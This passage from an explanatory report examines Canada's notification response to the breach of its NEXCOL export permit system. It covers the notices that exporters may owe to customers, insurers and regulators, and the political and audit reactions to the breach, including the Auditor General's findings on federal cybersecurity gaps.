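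On the evening of 1 December, a day after ordering officials to contact the affected users, Anand wrote that her department had "directly contacted all affected individuals and organizations to notify them of the data breach", according to an Al Jazeera report carried in the Dominican Republic Post's *Canada reveals 125,000 global affairs files were breached in cyberattacks* (2026).

Six days from discovery to notification is not obviously slow. Bell e-mailed its customers six days after the intrusion into its own systems. Officials at Global Affairs Canada had to work out who each of some 125,000 documents belonged to, and an early notice to the wrong companies would have alarmed them needlessly. But most of the delay came before the minister's order. Staff reached 4,600 parties within about a day of it, so missing contact details probably didn't cause the delay.

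"All affected" also means only those officials had identified by then, and the provisional count of 4,600 could grow. Caseway had received no notice, perhaps because the intruders did not reach its information. Trinh does not report whether Caseway had ever applied for a permit.

It is also unclear whether the department notified only the applicants or everyone named in each file. If it notified only applicants, Northlake would have heard about the breach, but Wisent's director and the American detector maker would not. Both could receive a fraudulent message about the sale without knowing that anyone had stolen the details.

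The text of the notices does not appear to be public, and Anand mentioned no help for recipients in her statement of 30 November. Quintet (2026) noted in *Canada Cyberattack* on 2 December that the government had not said whether any of the files were classified or what each business could expect to learn about its own losses. The government had also not given a separate count of businesses.

Those details determine whether a notice is useful. If a letter told Northlake only that the breach "affected" it, the company would have to assume that every application it had ever filed was exposed. A list of document names and the dates on which the intruders had access would let it warn the affected customers. Free credit monitoring, which companies often offer after a breach, could help a private applicant whose identity was stolen but not a manufacturer whose drawing was stolen. Exporters would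 benefit more from a telephone line on which permit officers could confirm whether a message was genuine.

### Notices that exporters may owe

An exporter that hears from the department may have to tell others. Anand gave no instructions on this in her 30 November statement, and the obligations will differ from one company to the next.

Notifying customers is most urgent, because the thieves could write to them at once. A sales contract may also require the exporter to notify the customer. Suppose Northlake's contract obliges it to tell Wisent within 72 hours of learning that someone has disclosed confidential terms. If Northlake received the department's notice at noon on 1 December, it would have until noon on 4 December, even if it did not know which documents the thieves took. A contract that covered only leaks from Northlake's own computers would not impose this deadline, though Northlake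 would still have good reason to call Wisent.

A cyber insurance policy might cover only attacks on the insured company's own systems, and so exclude a theft from a ministry. If a fraudster later used the stolen file to divert a payment, however, a different part of the policy might apply. The insurer could then ask why the company had not mentioned the breach earlier. Exporters can avoid that question by reporting the breach now, and they have little to lose by doing so.

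The Controlled Goods Program registers companies that possess or handle certain military goods and technology in Canada and requires them to report security breaches involving those items. It is unclear whether a company must report the theft of a drawing from another part of the government if the company had lawfully provided it. The program is also federal, but a company would be unwise to assume that Global Affairs Canada had passed the details to the program.

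American approvals can carry their own conditions, so Northlake would need to check the terms of its re-export authorization. The US State Department encourages companies to disclose possible violations of its rules on military technology, but a theft from a Canadian ministry is not obviously a violation by the exporter. Northlake would also need to warn the detector's manufacturer, which can better judge what a rival could learn from the technical description.

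To respond to a breach, a company must know what it filed. Gowling WLG advises exporters to keep records of all their export control assessments and permit applications, mainly to show that they followed the rules. After a breach, the same records also show what the thieves may have. A company without these records would have to retrieve its old applications from NEXCOL or ask the department for copies.

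### Political and regulatory reactions

Most of the public response has come from ministers. Carney promised to "tighten the fences" and said the government's new national security strategy, released a couple of weeks earlier, had identified this kind of threat. McGuinty described the attack as part of "a series of occurrences in the Western world" and pointed to earlier cases in Europe and the United States, according to the Dominican Republic Post. On 3 December the Cyber Centre said the government would keep strengthening its defences and work with partners in other sectors and abroad, The Canadian Press reported. None of them announced a specific measure for exporters.

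Neither the Privacy Commissioner, the opposition parties nor any parliamentary committee appears to have commented publicly on the breach by 5 December. The Commissioner's silence is weak evidence that the department did not file a report, since the office could be reviewing one without saying so.

The robotics executive was more critical of the government. The executive told Trinh that protecting defence companies' information is increasingly part of protecting national security, and that Ottawa does not seem to understand how AI has changed the threat. The executive called the situation "a cyber war", though officials have not established that a state was responsible.

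Quintet made a more specific criticism, citing an October 2025 report by Canada's Auditor General, who examines government spending and management for Parliament. The Auditor General found significant gaps in federal cybersecurity. The agencies that protect much of the federal network lacked a complete, current inventory of the systems and devices they were supposed to defend. Poor information sharing had also delayed the response to an attack in January 2024, probably the intrusion at Global Affairs Canada that month.

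An incomplete inventory matters when a new software flaw appears, because staff cannot patch a server they do not know about. Quintet acknowledges that there is no evidence these gaps caused the NEXCOL breach. The permit system may have been on every list and fully patched. But Parliament can start with the audit and ask whether NEXCOL was in the inventory on 25 November, and which of the Auditor General's findings the government had dealt with in the preceding 13 months.
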